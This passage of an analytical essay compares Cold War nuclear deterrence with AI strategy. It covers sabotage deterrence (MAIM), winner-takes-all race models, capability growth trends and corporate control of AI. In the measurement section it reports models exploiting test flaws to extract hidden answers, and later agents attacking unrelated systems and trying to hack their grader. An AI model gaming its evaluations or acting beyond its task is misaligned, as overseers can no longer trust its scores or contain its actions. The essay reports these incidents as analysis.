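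Fearon and Pimpale agree that countermeasures exist but disagree about whether a state that has fallen behind in AI could build enough of them in time. Pimpale reasonably argues that such a state might pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to defeat it. But a nuclear device hidden in a foreign port would be cheap, and it is not on Pimpale's list of six countermeasures. Present evidence favors Fearon's view on a deliberate first strike. It does less to rule out a long and expensive arms race, which he also considers possible.

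Both sides use ideas that strategists of the 1960s would recognise. Pimpale takes the comparison of missile and interceptor costs from the Cold War debate on missile defence, and the idea of counterforce is older than that debate. The two sides disagree about the values of N and s and about whether weapons would fail together. Their dispute somewhat supports the expectation that few new basic ideas will appear, but it does not support the expectation that experts will agree.

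### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM, short for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, applies deterrence to the development of AI itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and compare it with mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes in steps:

1. A state sees that a rival is trying to gain sole control of superintelligence.
2. It expects a disaster either way. If the rival keeps control of the system, the rival can dominate everyone else, and if the rival loses control, the system itself threatens everyone.
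3. It therefore prefers to disable the project. It can start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and can go on to open attacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. The rival foresees this and does not make the attempt.

A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, when nobody doubts what has happened. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to sabotage a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, so the government must act on a forecast. MAIM also threatens to make the attempt fail, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens to punish a state for an attack that may have succeeded.

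Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential attacker. Each probability in the table is Delaney's own and assumes the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | A small lead could grow fast once AI automates AI research | Even superintelligence may not overcome China's nuclear deterrent |
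| China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | No American promise made now could bind a dominant United States later | China will fear escalation, and there is no obvious point at which to act |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Development might continue in underground or widely scattered data centres |

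Two conclusions follow if the claims are true. The descriptive conclusion is that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. Delaney multiplies the three probabilities and gets about 25 percent. This result is sensitive to small changes of opinion, rising to 39 percent if every probability is ten points higher and falling to 15 percent if every one is ten points lower.

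Delaney judges that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to build up their AI slowly while each remains able to sabotage the other, but gives no probability for this judgement. It depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help researchers solve alignment, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. People who weigh these differently favour opposite policies. Supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want security so tight that rivals cannot see in. Those who would rather the United States raced ahead should want hardened data centres and threats of severe retaliation.

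Analysts also disagree about whether the threat is feasible. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is now very concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set AI back by years. But a threat that depends on nuclear weapons is much harder to believe, which was also the problem with threatening nuclear war to defend West Berlin.

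Fearon's argument gives another reason to doubt MAIM. If China's nuclear forces would still protect it from an American superintelligence, China has much less reason to risk attacking first. Anyone who accepts that nuclear deterrence survives AGI should therefore lower Delaney's first probability.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also borrow from the Cold War but recommend almost the reverse of MAIM. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to prepare defences against its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The disagreement resembles the one over missile defence. In his chapter for Perry World House, Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

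### When a state would attack

Sabotage is worthwhile for a state when r·q·L > C. Here r is the chance that the attack works, and q now stands for the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that the rival's project will bring a decisive advantage. L is the loss the state would suffer if the rival gained that advantage, and C is the loss it would incur by attacking. With r = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 5, the threshold for q is 10 percent, so a government should attack if it puts q at 12 percent but not if it puts q at 8 percent.

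The margin was far wider in the nuclear case. If an attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it hoped to gain by attacking, deterrence holds whenever the probability of retaliation is above 1 percent, and an attacker facing a well-protected force would put it near 99 percent. Strategists could make large errors in their estimates and still give the same advice. Experts differ over the chance of a decisive AI advantage by far more than the few percentage points that separate attacking from waiting, so they could all accept the inequality and still never agree on what to do.

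The cost of attacking, C, matters as much as q. With r and L unchanged, the threshold for q is 2 percent when C = 1, and the attack is never worthwhile when C = 50. Mueller warns in a footnote that defences deter only if attacking is not cheap, since a state has little reason to forgo a nearly free attack even when it will probably fail. A cyberattack that works one time in twenty and costs 0.1 is worthwhile once q exceeds 2 percent.

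Much of C comes from possible retaliation, so it depends on whether the victim can find out who attacked. Suppose the attack itself costs 1 and retaliation would cost the attacker 40. If the victim has a 10 percent chance of identifying the attacker, C is 5 and the threshold for q is 10 percent. If that chance rises to 50 percent, C becomes 21 and the threshold rises to 42 percent. This supports Mueller's view that better means of tracing attacks are plainly desirable.

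The inequality also leaves out alternatives to attacking. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the results and use them more effectively. Sabotage would then destroy work that China hoped to steal. An attack may also only postpone the loss. Its benefit is then the value of the delay, which could be well below L. Both considerations raise the threshold, but neither makes q easier to estimate.

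### What a rival can see

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Within days an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive debris, and on 23 September President Truman announced that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. The CIA had thought 1953 the most likely date for a first test, but the debris left scientists in little doubt that one had already taken place.

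No comparable event marks when an AI project becomes dangerous to a rival. Some strategists point to the stage when AI systems speed up AI research, but Delaney calls even that fuzzy and continuous. The leading country could also add computing power in steps, each too small to provoke an attack. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to monitor progress towards AGI precisely.

Whether people agree depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. Suppose one analyst puts q at 5 percent and another at 6 percent, and both learn of a huge training run that is twice as likely if the project is heading for a decisive advantage as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, their estimates rise to 9.5 and 11.3 percent, on opposite sides of the 10 percent threshold. Evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the project is heading for a decisive advantage, which is closer to finding bomb debris, would have raised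 both estimates above 98 percent.

AI differs less from nuclear weapons for a government that wants to prevent a rival's breakthrough. By the time American aircraft found debris from the Soviet test, the Soviet bomb already existed. To stop it by force, Washington would have had to act on the CIA's poor forecasts. MAIM puts governments in much the same position as American officials before August 1949. The nuclear theory that settled was mostly about what to do once both sides had the bomb, when the important facts were easier to see.

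Delaney gives two replies to the objection that there are no clear red lines. The first is that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever fire. The second is that a state can reveal its limits gradually, starting with small acts of sabotage that leave time to negotiate. Both replies are reasonable for attacks that the victim notices and can trace, but a victim that thinks its training run simply failed learns very little from covert sabotage.

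Since leaders cannot observe the threshold, they act on what they believe about it. Mueller argues that for deterrence and stability, the actual pace of progress matters less than decision-makers' beliefs about it. A state might attack to stop a weapon that could never have worked. Exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* provide some support for Mueller's argument. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the American government to respond more aggressively, in ways that would have bypassed its usual procedures. But they did not face the consequences of a real war, so their choices may be a poor guide to what a president would do.

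If beliefs matter this much, public claims about AI affect the danger. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts the American government could do much to moderate expectations, because companies that want investment have strong reasons to raise them. In the inequality, a sales pitch that raises a rival's estimate of q from 8 to 12 percent has the same effect as a real advance that raises it by the same amount.

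### Races in which the winner takes everything

A state can respond to a rival's AI project by sabotaging it or by trying to finish first. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (January 2026) argues that AGI turns the nuclear stalemate into a race. In its account, each government knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid that the other will get it first. Both rush to deploy it because only the winner gains supremacy, while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

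The formal version comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Let V be the value of being first with AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it is aligned. D is the loss that each side suffers if it is not. In a pure winner-takes-all race, the payoffs are:

- for the side that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the side that comes second: −(1 − π)D

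The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever πV > I, however large D is. With π = 0.5, I = 10 and D = 1,000, each side will race for any prize worth more than 20, but deploying the system has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If D doubles, the lower limit stays at 20 and the upper limit rises to 2,020, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either side.

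Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If both sides can retaliate, a state that does not strike first survives, and its payoff from waiting is about zero. The damage therefore counts only against attacking. With the same figures, and π now being the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, a state would attack only for a prize worth more than 1,020, and this threshold rises with D.

If the result is right, it adds to deterrence theory. Schelling and Halperin based their case for arms control on an interest that rivals share. That shared interest also exists in Tan's race, but it doesn't affect when either side deploys. Economists had models of technology races by the 1980s, so the method is not new, but the conclusion is quite unlike the familiar nuclear one.

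This result, however, depends on Tan's assumption that if one side waits, the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. Suppose instead that the rival will also wait with probability w, and that the catastrophe will then not happen. Leading is then better only if πV > I + w(1 − π)D, so the threshold depends on D again. When D is large, even a small chance that the rival will wait raises the threshold considerably. With the same figures, it rises from 20 to 120 if w = 0.1 and to 520 if w = 0.5.

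The other doubtful assumption is that the loser gets nothing. Tan's full model includes a share S of the prize for the side that comes second, and the threshold is then I/((1 − 2S)π). It is 20 when S is zero and 100 when S is 0.4, and it has no finite value when S reaches one half, because nobody then gains by going first. Fearon's argument is a reason to think S is well above zero for a country with secure nuclear forces, because it would keep its independence even if it came second. Sam Roggeveen notes that coming second, third or even fourth in developing nuclear weapons may not have made much difference during the Cold War. Tan proposes slowing the race through agreements to share the prize and by making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

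Concern for safety can make matters worse by giving a developer an extra reason to go first if it thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's. The added benefit it sees in going first equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances. With D at 1,000 and a difference of five percentage points, that benefit is 50, which exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. If both sides think this way, at least one is wrong. A donor who wants to support the most careful laboratory faces the same difficulty, because most laboratories can tell themselves that they are the careful one.

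Other formal work reaches different conclusions about whether danger restrains rivals. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the race as a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. By Tan's account, they find that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. They model a choice made before the race begins, while Tan models one made when the rival is already accelerating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a similar game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most growth, but the players sabotage each other, and the chance of sudden "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. When Root adds risks that build up over time,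 such as misuse and misalignment, cooperation becomes possible again.

Much of the disagreement is about w, the chance that a rival will hold back if given the opportunity. Its value depends on what particular governments and companies would do and how many of them there are, so it can't be derived by algebra alone. If ten developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is only about 35 percent.

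## Measurements of technical change in nuclear weapons and in AI

The power of a single nuclear bomb nearly stopped growing in the 1950s, but missile accuracy, the number of warheads per missile and methods of finding submarines kept changing. How much the contrast with AI matters depends on how fast each of these changed and which ones deterrence theory relied on.

### What the hydrogen bomb fixed

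The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, at Enewetak atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was about 10.4 megatons, nearly 700 times as large. Much of the increase came in that one test, because the largest earlier test, in 1951, had yielded only about 225 kilotons. Averaged over the seven years, the growth amounts to a doubling every nine months.

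Yields then almost stopped growing. The largest American test, in 1954, reached 15 megatons, and a Soviet test in 1961 reached 50, which is still the record. Bigger bombs had little military use, since a 10-megaton bomb could already destroy most of a large city. The radius of severe blast damage also grows only with the cube root of the yield, so the earlier 700-fold increase multiplied the radius by about nine, while going from 10 to 50 megatons increased it by only 70 percent. The yield of American missile warheads later fell, from about 9 megatons on the Titan II of 1963 to about 0.3 megatons on the MX of 1986.

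The hydrogen bomb settled D, the damage from retaliation, in the deterrence condition qD > G. A government could now assume that any weapon that got through would destroy a city, and later increases in yield did not change the advice based on that assumption. But q, the probability of effective retaliation, remained unsettled because a retaliatory force still had to clear all of Wohlstetter's hurdles. The bomb also did not fix how long leaders would have to decide. A bomber took many hours to fly between the superpowers, while the missiles of the 1960s took about thirty minutes.

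Accuracy kept improving for decades. Engineers measure it by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. That radius was about 2 kilometres for the first Minuteman missiles, which the US Air Force began to deploy in 1962, and about 100 metres for the MX. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a buried silo grows only with the cube root of its yield, so making a warhead twenty times as accurate increases the threat to the silo as much as making it 8,000 times as powerful. A common index of this threat is K = Y^(2/3)/C², where Y is the yield in megatons and C is the radius in kilometres. An early Minuteman warhead of about 1 megaton has an index of 0.25, and an MX warhead of 0.3 megatons has an index of about 45. The MX also carried ten warheads and the early Minuteman one, so the index per missile rose about 1,800-fold in 24 years.

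Strategists kept their main concepts throughout this thousandfold growth. But some of that growth was wasted, because landing closer adds nothing when a warhead can already destroy its target silo.

Submarine detection has no public series of this kind, because navies keep their best results secret. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give early warning of passing missile submarines. It also mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy effort to train AI to outperform people at tracking. Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to attack, so q depends most on how well they can be detected, which is also what outsiders know least about.

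### Computing power and algorithms

The most straightforward measure for AI is the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that this has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT, it grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further in the latest data, but the change is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in the sales figures.

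The series covers the computing power that the whole industry adds each quarter, so it does not show how much any one laboratory has or how anyone uses it. The location of chips also matters, because a developer can train a more capable model with more chips in one place. By another count from Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

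Better methods add to the effect of more chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing power. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, so it leaves out anything the benchmarks don't measure. The gains from methods and chips can't simply be multiplied (6 × 2.5) to get fifteenfold progress a year, because many of the chips serve customers instead of training new models, and a method that saves a lot of computing on one task may save little on another. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

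Test scores come closer to measuring what AI can do, but they soon approach their maximum. When Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not quite comparable because of the revision, but it can hardly explain a rise of that size. The test can now measure almost no further improvement. Its answers are also easy to check, which is seldom true of a judgement about how a rival government would react to a threat.

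### The length of tasks that AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to avoid the ceiling by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals are timed on each task. The AI system then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A system with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

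In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and about every 131 days since 2023. METR's newest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

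The pace has surprised people who study it closely. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below roughly 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reported that by March one model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and that the forecast seemed much too conservative. The November figure of a working week, or around 40 hours, is near the top of the predicted range, although METR had added longer tasks to its tests in the meantime.

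The rate of growth is better established than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Cheating by the models causes larger problems. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that revealed the answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

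Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also represent unequal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't show that ability grows steadily.

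For strategy, the more serious gap is between the tests and ordinary work. METR's older tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each had clear instructions and a checkable result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems completed and 41 times as long as those Google's completed. The paper also finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete internally grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Task length can therefore grow quickly on the tests while growing more slowly in ordinary work.

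The November report included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strategy has more in common with these tasks than with debugging a program, so a tenfold annual rise in task length is weak evidence of how soon AI could do a strategist's work.

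The table compares the nuclear and AI series. The doubling times assume smooth growth between the dates, an assumption that fits the hydrogen bomb poorly.

| Quantity | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of the largest bomb | 1945–1952 | about 700-fold in all | 9 months |
| Yield of the largest bomb | 1952–1961 | about 5-fold in all | 4 years |
| Threat to silos from one American missile | 1962–1986 | about 1,800-fold in all | 27 months |
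| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2025 estimate | 6-fold a year | 4 to 5 months |
| Length of tasks AI can finish | November 2026 estimate | 10-fold a year | 3.6 months |

The AI measures are growing faster than missile accuracy improved, but the supply of AI chips is growing no faster than bomb yields did just before the golden age of nuclear strategy. The rate of growth alone is therefore a weak reason to expect AI strategy to remain unsettled. But yields had nearly stopped growing by the time strategists wrote most of their lasting work, and none of the AI measures has stopped growing.

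### Ten years at the present rate

Schelling, in a passage that Gavin quotes, recalled that the ideas behind strategic stability were simple but had taken "more than a decade to become obvious". Suppose AI strategists also need ten years to find equivalent ideas, and the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter keeps doubling every nine months. That total would double about 13.3 times in ten years (120/9), so the chips sold each quarter would then provide roughly 10,000 times (2^13.3) as much computing power as those sold when the strategists began.

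The 10,000-fold figure is arithmetic, not a forecast. The same calculation, done in 1952 for the yield of the largest bomb, would have predicted a weapon of about 100,000 megatons by 1962, which is 2,000 times the actual record of 50 megatons. Even if a dollar bought 100 times as much computing power in ten years' time, buyers would still have to spend 100 times as much as they do now to reach the 10,000-fold figure.

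The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time lengthened to 18 months immediately, the ten-year increase would be about 100-fold. If it stayed at nine months for two years and then lengthened to 18, the increase would be about 250-fold. A theory that depended on the quantity that changed might not hold after even a 100-fold increase.

### Which changes alter a premise

A technical change alters a strategic premise when it reverses the theory's advice, and many large changes do not. If retaliation would already do 100 times as much harm as an attacker hopes to gain, a 1 percent chance of it is enough to deter the attack. Doubling the damage lowers that threshold only to half a percent, which makes no difference to a government that puts the chance of retaliation near 99 percent. Better submarine detection could reverse the advice because it lowers the chance of retaliation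 itself.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), considers what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The next ten years would then bring a century of progress at the earlier rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went on patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond where its designers expected it to be when the submarine retired.

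Sensing could improve a great deal without undermining the premise. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy finds each one independently. If the enemy has a 50 percent chance of finding any given submarine, its chance of finding all ten is about 0.1 percent. That rises to about 35 percent if the chance for each submarine is 90 percent, and to about 90 percent if it is 99 percent. An attacker with 100 times as much to lose as to gain has to be 99 percent sure of finding all ten, so it would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. Raising the chance for each submarine from 10 to 90 percent would be a major engineering achievement, but on these figures it would still not justify an attack. Gaining the last few percentage points would, and that could happen suddenly if a single breakthrough exposed every submarine at once.

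Pruet and colleagues present this as a scenario and acknowledge that nobody has a sound way to project how far AI will speed up science. Sea trials and manufacturing might delay the sensors, and the same science could make submarines quieter. Still, the example shows that a change in speed can matter even when the direction of change is familiar. The improvement in missile accuracy between 1962 and 1986 would take less than two and a half years at ten times the pace, less time than a navy needs to design and build a submarine.

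Cold War theorists assumed that a defender would have time to respond. Suppose that a state has 100 weapons, each with a 5 percent chance of surviving a first strike, and can double its force every ten years. If enemy improvements halve the survival chance every ten years, the expected number of survivors stays at five. If they halve it every five years, the expected number falls to 2.5 after ten years and 1.25 after twenty, and the chance that nothing survives rises from under 1 percent to 8 percent and then to 29 percent. The concept of a second-strike capability is unchanged, but the old advice to build more weapons or protect them better no longer works, because it depends on slower technical progress.

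Defenders of the plateau analogy can reply that strategy depends on a few thresholds, so how fast technology approaches them raises no new questions. Nuclear history gives this reply some support, since the strategists who thought mutual vulnerability was robust expected it to survive later changes in weapons. AI strategists could likewise work out now what a government should do if AI cannot find every submarine, and what it should do if AI can. Growth in computing power would then affect only when the government should switch from the first set of advice to the second.

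The reply is convincing where people can name the threshold in advance, but for AI they often can't. Pruet and colleagues list possible disruptions in stealth materials, undersea sensing, code-breaking and batteries, each with its own effect on deterrence, and add that some of the most important past discoveries came as a surprise. They also describe thresholds in planning, where a move may look attractive for eleven steps and turn out to be a trap at the twelfth. A planner who can see five or ten steps ahead falls into the trap, but one who can see twelve avoids it. Small, steady gains in planning could therefore suddenly change what a commander can do, and no benchmark yet shows where those changes will occur.

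### Continuous and all-or-nothing advantages

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its position. It likens AI to electricity or the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well they work. A table comparing the technologies in Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) likewise lists only AI as having advantages that "don't plateau", though they offer no separate argument for this.

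The contrast is real but overstated. A crude bomb may well deter an invasion, as Fearon's example of North Korea suggests. But merely having nuclear weapons is not enough to deter another nuclear power, as Wohlstetter argued about the ten bombers. The value of nuclear weapons rose steeply with the first few that could survive an attack, then levelled off because there was a limit to how much damage could matter to an enemy. Strategists could therefore ask how many weapons were enough and expect the answer to last.

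In AI, how large a lead is enough depends on the rate of progress. If a rival stays exactly six months behind and the relevant ability doubles every nine months, the leader is always about 1.6 times as capable as the rival. If the ability doubles every 3.6 months, the same six-month delay makes the leader about 3.2 times as capable. Advice that was sound for the smaller gap may therefore fail when progress speeds up.

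That is a reason to expect the practical advice to keep changing, but a weaker reason to expect new basic ideas. States have always had to think about gradual advantages in industry and technology, and much existing theory covers them. Continuous value may even make AI easier to think about. Pruet and colleagues compare gradual improvement in AI as a country invests more with a sudden jump in AI's abilities. When improvement is gradual, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, because it loses more from a war than from its rival's next advance. It may prefer to attack if it expects a jump.

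AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage and so make AI all-or-nothing after all. This matters because much of AI macrostrategy is about superintelligence. If superintelligence does give a lasting advantage, the race and sabotage models apply, and their conclusions depend on a single threshold. Otherwise, strategists will have to keep revising their estimates of how much each lead is worth. Present measurements can't show which is true, because a benchmark may improve smoothly even when what a state can do with the technology changes suddenly.

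### Slow adoption and slower progress

Abilities in a laboratory have no effect on the balance of power until somebody uses them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues when he compared armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If institutions take ten years to absorb a new tool, strategists have perhaps ten years to think about it, however often benchmark scores double.

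The argument is persuasive for nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities, and that a major obstacle to adopting AI in the American armed forces is how hard it is to fully validate in critical systems. It also predicts that governments will take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. But this caution could weaken when it is most needed, because a state that feared its submarines would not survive would have more reason to adopt AI quickly.

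Adoption is much faster where individuals can decide for themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, and that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents, valued at market prices, about every month. Slow adoption by armies and ministries would not delay a strategic change that began inside an AI company. A rival can also come to fear a new system before any army adopts it.

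AI progress could slow, as growth in bomb yields did. Chip sales are already growing more slowly than in 2023, and computing power could become too expensive to keep doubling. If the AI series flattened over the next few years, strategists could work with something like the stable D of the late 1950s, and this objection to the plateau analogy would be much weaker.

The best evidence in the other direction comes from inside Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR estimated that the company's progress on a composite of benchmarks had become about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained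 much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. Bomb yields had no such feedback, since a larger bomb did not help physicists design the next one. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Strategists outside the company therefore have little way to check whether the acceleration is likely to last.

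## Observed differences in who builds the technology and how many rivals there are

Anthropic could withhold evidence about its rate of progress because it owns its models and the records of how it built them. No nuclear contractor had that freedom. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the American plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a federal commission ownership of the country's bomb materials and the plants that made them. Companies still designed missiles and made parts, but the government decided what to build, how many to buy and when anyone could use them.

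### Companies as builders

Companies produced 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The latest count is in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. For 2025 it lists 87 notable models from companies, five from companies working with universities, one from a university alone and two from all other sources. It doesn't list governments separately, but governments working alone can have produced at most two of the 95.

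The figures come from a list that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. It would miss any models that an army or intelligence agency keeps secret. It also counts a minor model from a large company the same as one that advances the field. Neither problem is likely to reverse a ratio of 87 to two.

The companies also publish less about their systems than they used to. In 2025 developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems. Most nuclear strategists also lacked access to secret plans, but the government that paid for RAND's advice had them. A government that takes advice on AI strategy may lack the same information about these systems as its advisers do.

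### How private control could keep strategy unsettled

A company that develops AI sets its own policy on when to train, release or withhold a model. It earns more under some policies than others, and it can change its policy without a treaty, a law or an election. Advice that assumed the old policy may then be useless. If this happens often enough, strategists spend their time catching up with companies and never develop a lasting strategy.

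Anthropic's positions changed quickly in 2026. In February the company dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic and other safety advocates had so far focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, which had felt like all that was possible but were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he was now asking for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research.

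By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and proposed that companies, and then governments, agree on limits to the rate of progress. At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or release.

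He gave two reasons for the change in September. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Both are sensible reasons to revise a policy, and a government might have changed its mind just as fast. But a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn fits this account less well. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the leaked draft much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress, and thinks it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent.

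Rapid policy changes do not by themselves keep a field from settling. American nuclear doctrine changed rapidly in the 1950s, and nuclear strategy still settled. Most of what Amodei proposes is familiar from other industries. He compares the embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and governments already license medicines and aircraft. Private control has so far made it harder for experts to agree on a lasting policy, but there is much less evidence that it has produced basic ideas for strategists to discover.

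### What the companies and their critics say

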